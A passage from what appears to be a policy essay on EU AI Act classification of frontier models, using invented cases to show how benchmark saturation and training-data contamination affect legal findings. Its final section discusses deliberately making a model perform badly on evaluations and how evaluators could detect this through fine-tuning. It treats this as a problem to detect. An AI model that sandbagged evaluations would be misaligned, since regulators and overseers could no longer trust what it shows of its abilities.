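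Refusing access even to the outside expert should be the Commission's last resort. The implementing regulation allows this in exceptional cases, when disclosure would harm the party that supplied a document more than it would help the defence. The owner of a private benchmark might claim this exception. If the Commission agreed, the fairest course would be to use a different test.

### Two invented cases

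Suppose a company trains a model called Wren with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Wren scores 95% on three well-known public tests, and so does a frontier model. The scientific panel sends an alert, and the Commission considers designating Wren.

The Commission has to establish that Wren matches the frontier. Its evaluators first give the public tests to a model known to be weaker, and that model scores 94%. The tests therefore can't distinguish a frontier model from a weaker one, so Wren's 95% is no evidence that it matches the frontier.

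The evaluators then write 1,000 harder questions that none of the models has seen. The frontier model scores 60%, the known weaker model 40% and Wren 43%. The rule sets the margin at 10 points, half the gap between the two known models. Wren trails the frontier model by 17 points, with a range of 13 to 21. Even the low end is above the margin, so Wren is behind. The Commission can't designate Wren for matching the frontier, but it could still rely on other criteria, such as the number of business users.

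If Wren had scored 56% on the new questions, the range would have been 0 to 8 and the result would have been a match. The Commission would then have had good evidence for designation, as long as the test covered enough of the relevant skills.

In the second case, a company trains a model called Heron with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. At release, the company advertises a score of 92% on a public science test, where the reference model scores 94%. The company then notifies the Commission and argues that Heron's score is inflated because half the test questions and their answers were in its training data.

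Proof of the leak doesn't establish how capable Heron is. If Heron got every exposed question right, its success rate on the rest would be 84%. If exposure made no difference, that rate would be 92%. The reference model may have seen the same questions, so the company can't lower only Heron's score and then compare it with the published 94%.

The company has to show a gap on questions that neither model has seen. Suppose an independent evaluator gives Heron the same 1,000 new questions as Wren. If Heron scores 43%, it is behind, and the company has a serious argument against classification. If it scores 56%, the argument fails even though the leak was real. If it scores 50%, the gap could be anywhere from 6 to 14 points, so the result is inconclusive and the presumption stands.

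Even a score of 43% might not be enough by itself. The guidelines require arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and Heron's training used three times the threshold compute. The company would be wise to show similar gaps in several fields, including long tasks that use software tools.

The company doesn't strictly need to prove contamination, but the contamination file makes the gap more credible by explaining why the two tests disagree.

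### Who loses when no test can decide?

The same test result can have different legal consequences on each side of the compute threshold.

| Test result | Model below the threshold | Model above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Supports designation | Presumption stands |
| Undecided | Commission has not proved a match | Presumption stands |
| Behind | No designation for matching the frontier | Supports the provider's case for exemption |
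| No available test separates the known models | Commission has not proved a match | Presumption stands |

If no test works, two equally capable models could have different legal duties because one used 9 × 10^24 FLOP in training and the other 1.1 × 10^25. Using a compute threshold is defensible under this uncertainty, since the law needs a default and compute is easier to measure than capability. But the threshold will sometimes burden a weaker model above it and miss a frontier-level model below it.

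The default is harder to defend if the Commission controls the only useful tests. A provider above the threshold can't use saturated public benchmarks to prove that its model falls short of the frontier, and it may be unable to build a secret test or run a restricted reference model. If so, it could never rebut the presumption in practice. If the provider identifies a specific fault in the public tests and offers its model for testing, the Commission should run a better test where one exists. The Act does not expressly require this, but it would give the provider's right to submit arguments some practical value.

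In an undecided case, both sides could also turn to the other kinds of evidence that Annex XIII and the guidelines allow.

### Incentives to score high and low

High scores attract customers and investors, but low scores can help a provider avoid the extra duties. A provider may therefore advertise a model as equal to the best, then tell the Commission that the model is well behind. The record should include every score the provider has published, and the provider should have to explain any large difference between those scores and what it tells the Commission. Fines for misleading answers to information requests give it some reason to be honest.

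A developer that leaves test questions in its training data can advertise the higher score and also argue that the score is unreliable. Basing the legal finding on new questions removes that argument, because proof that the old questions leaked would not by itself lower the model's measured ability.

Classification may also have some commercial value. Rhein-Zeitung reports Virkkunen's view that AI companies' warnings about extreme dangers could be partly marketing. A company might similarly welcome official confirmation that its model is among the most advanced. For a small developer or an open-source project, the extra duties are more likely to outweigh this benefit.

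The Commission has an incentive to choose cheap, familiar tests and to rely on providers' own results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter whose signatories argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

Secret questions don't stop a provider from making a model perform badly on purpose. The evaluator should test the same version that customers use and compare the test results with the model's performance in ordinary use. An evaluator with access to the parameters could also fine-tune the model briefly on similar tasks. If Heron's score rose from 43% to 58% after a few hundred examples, the original score would probably understate its ability. The evaluator would have to give the reference model the same training, because fine-tuning can also raise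 the score of a model that wasn't made to perform badly.
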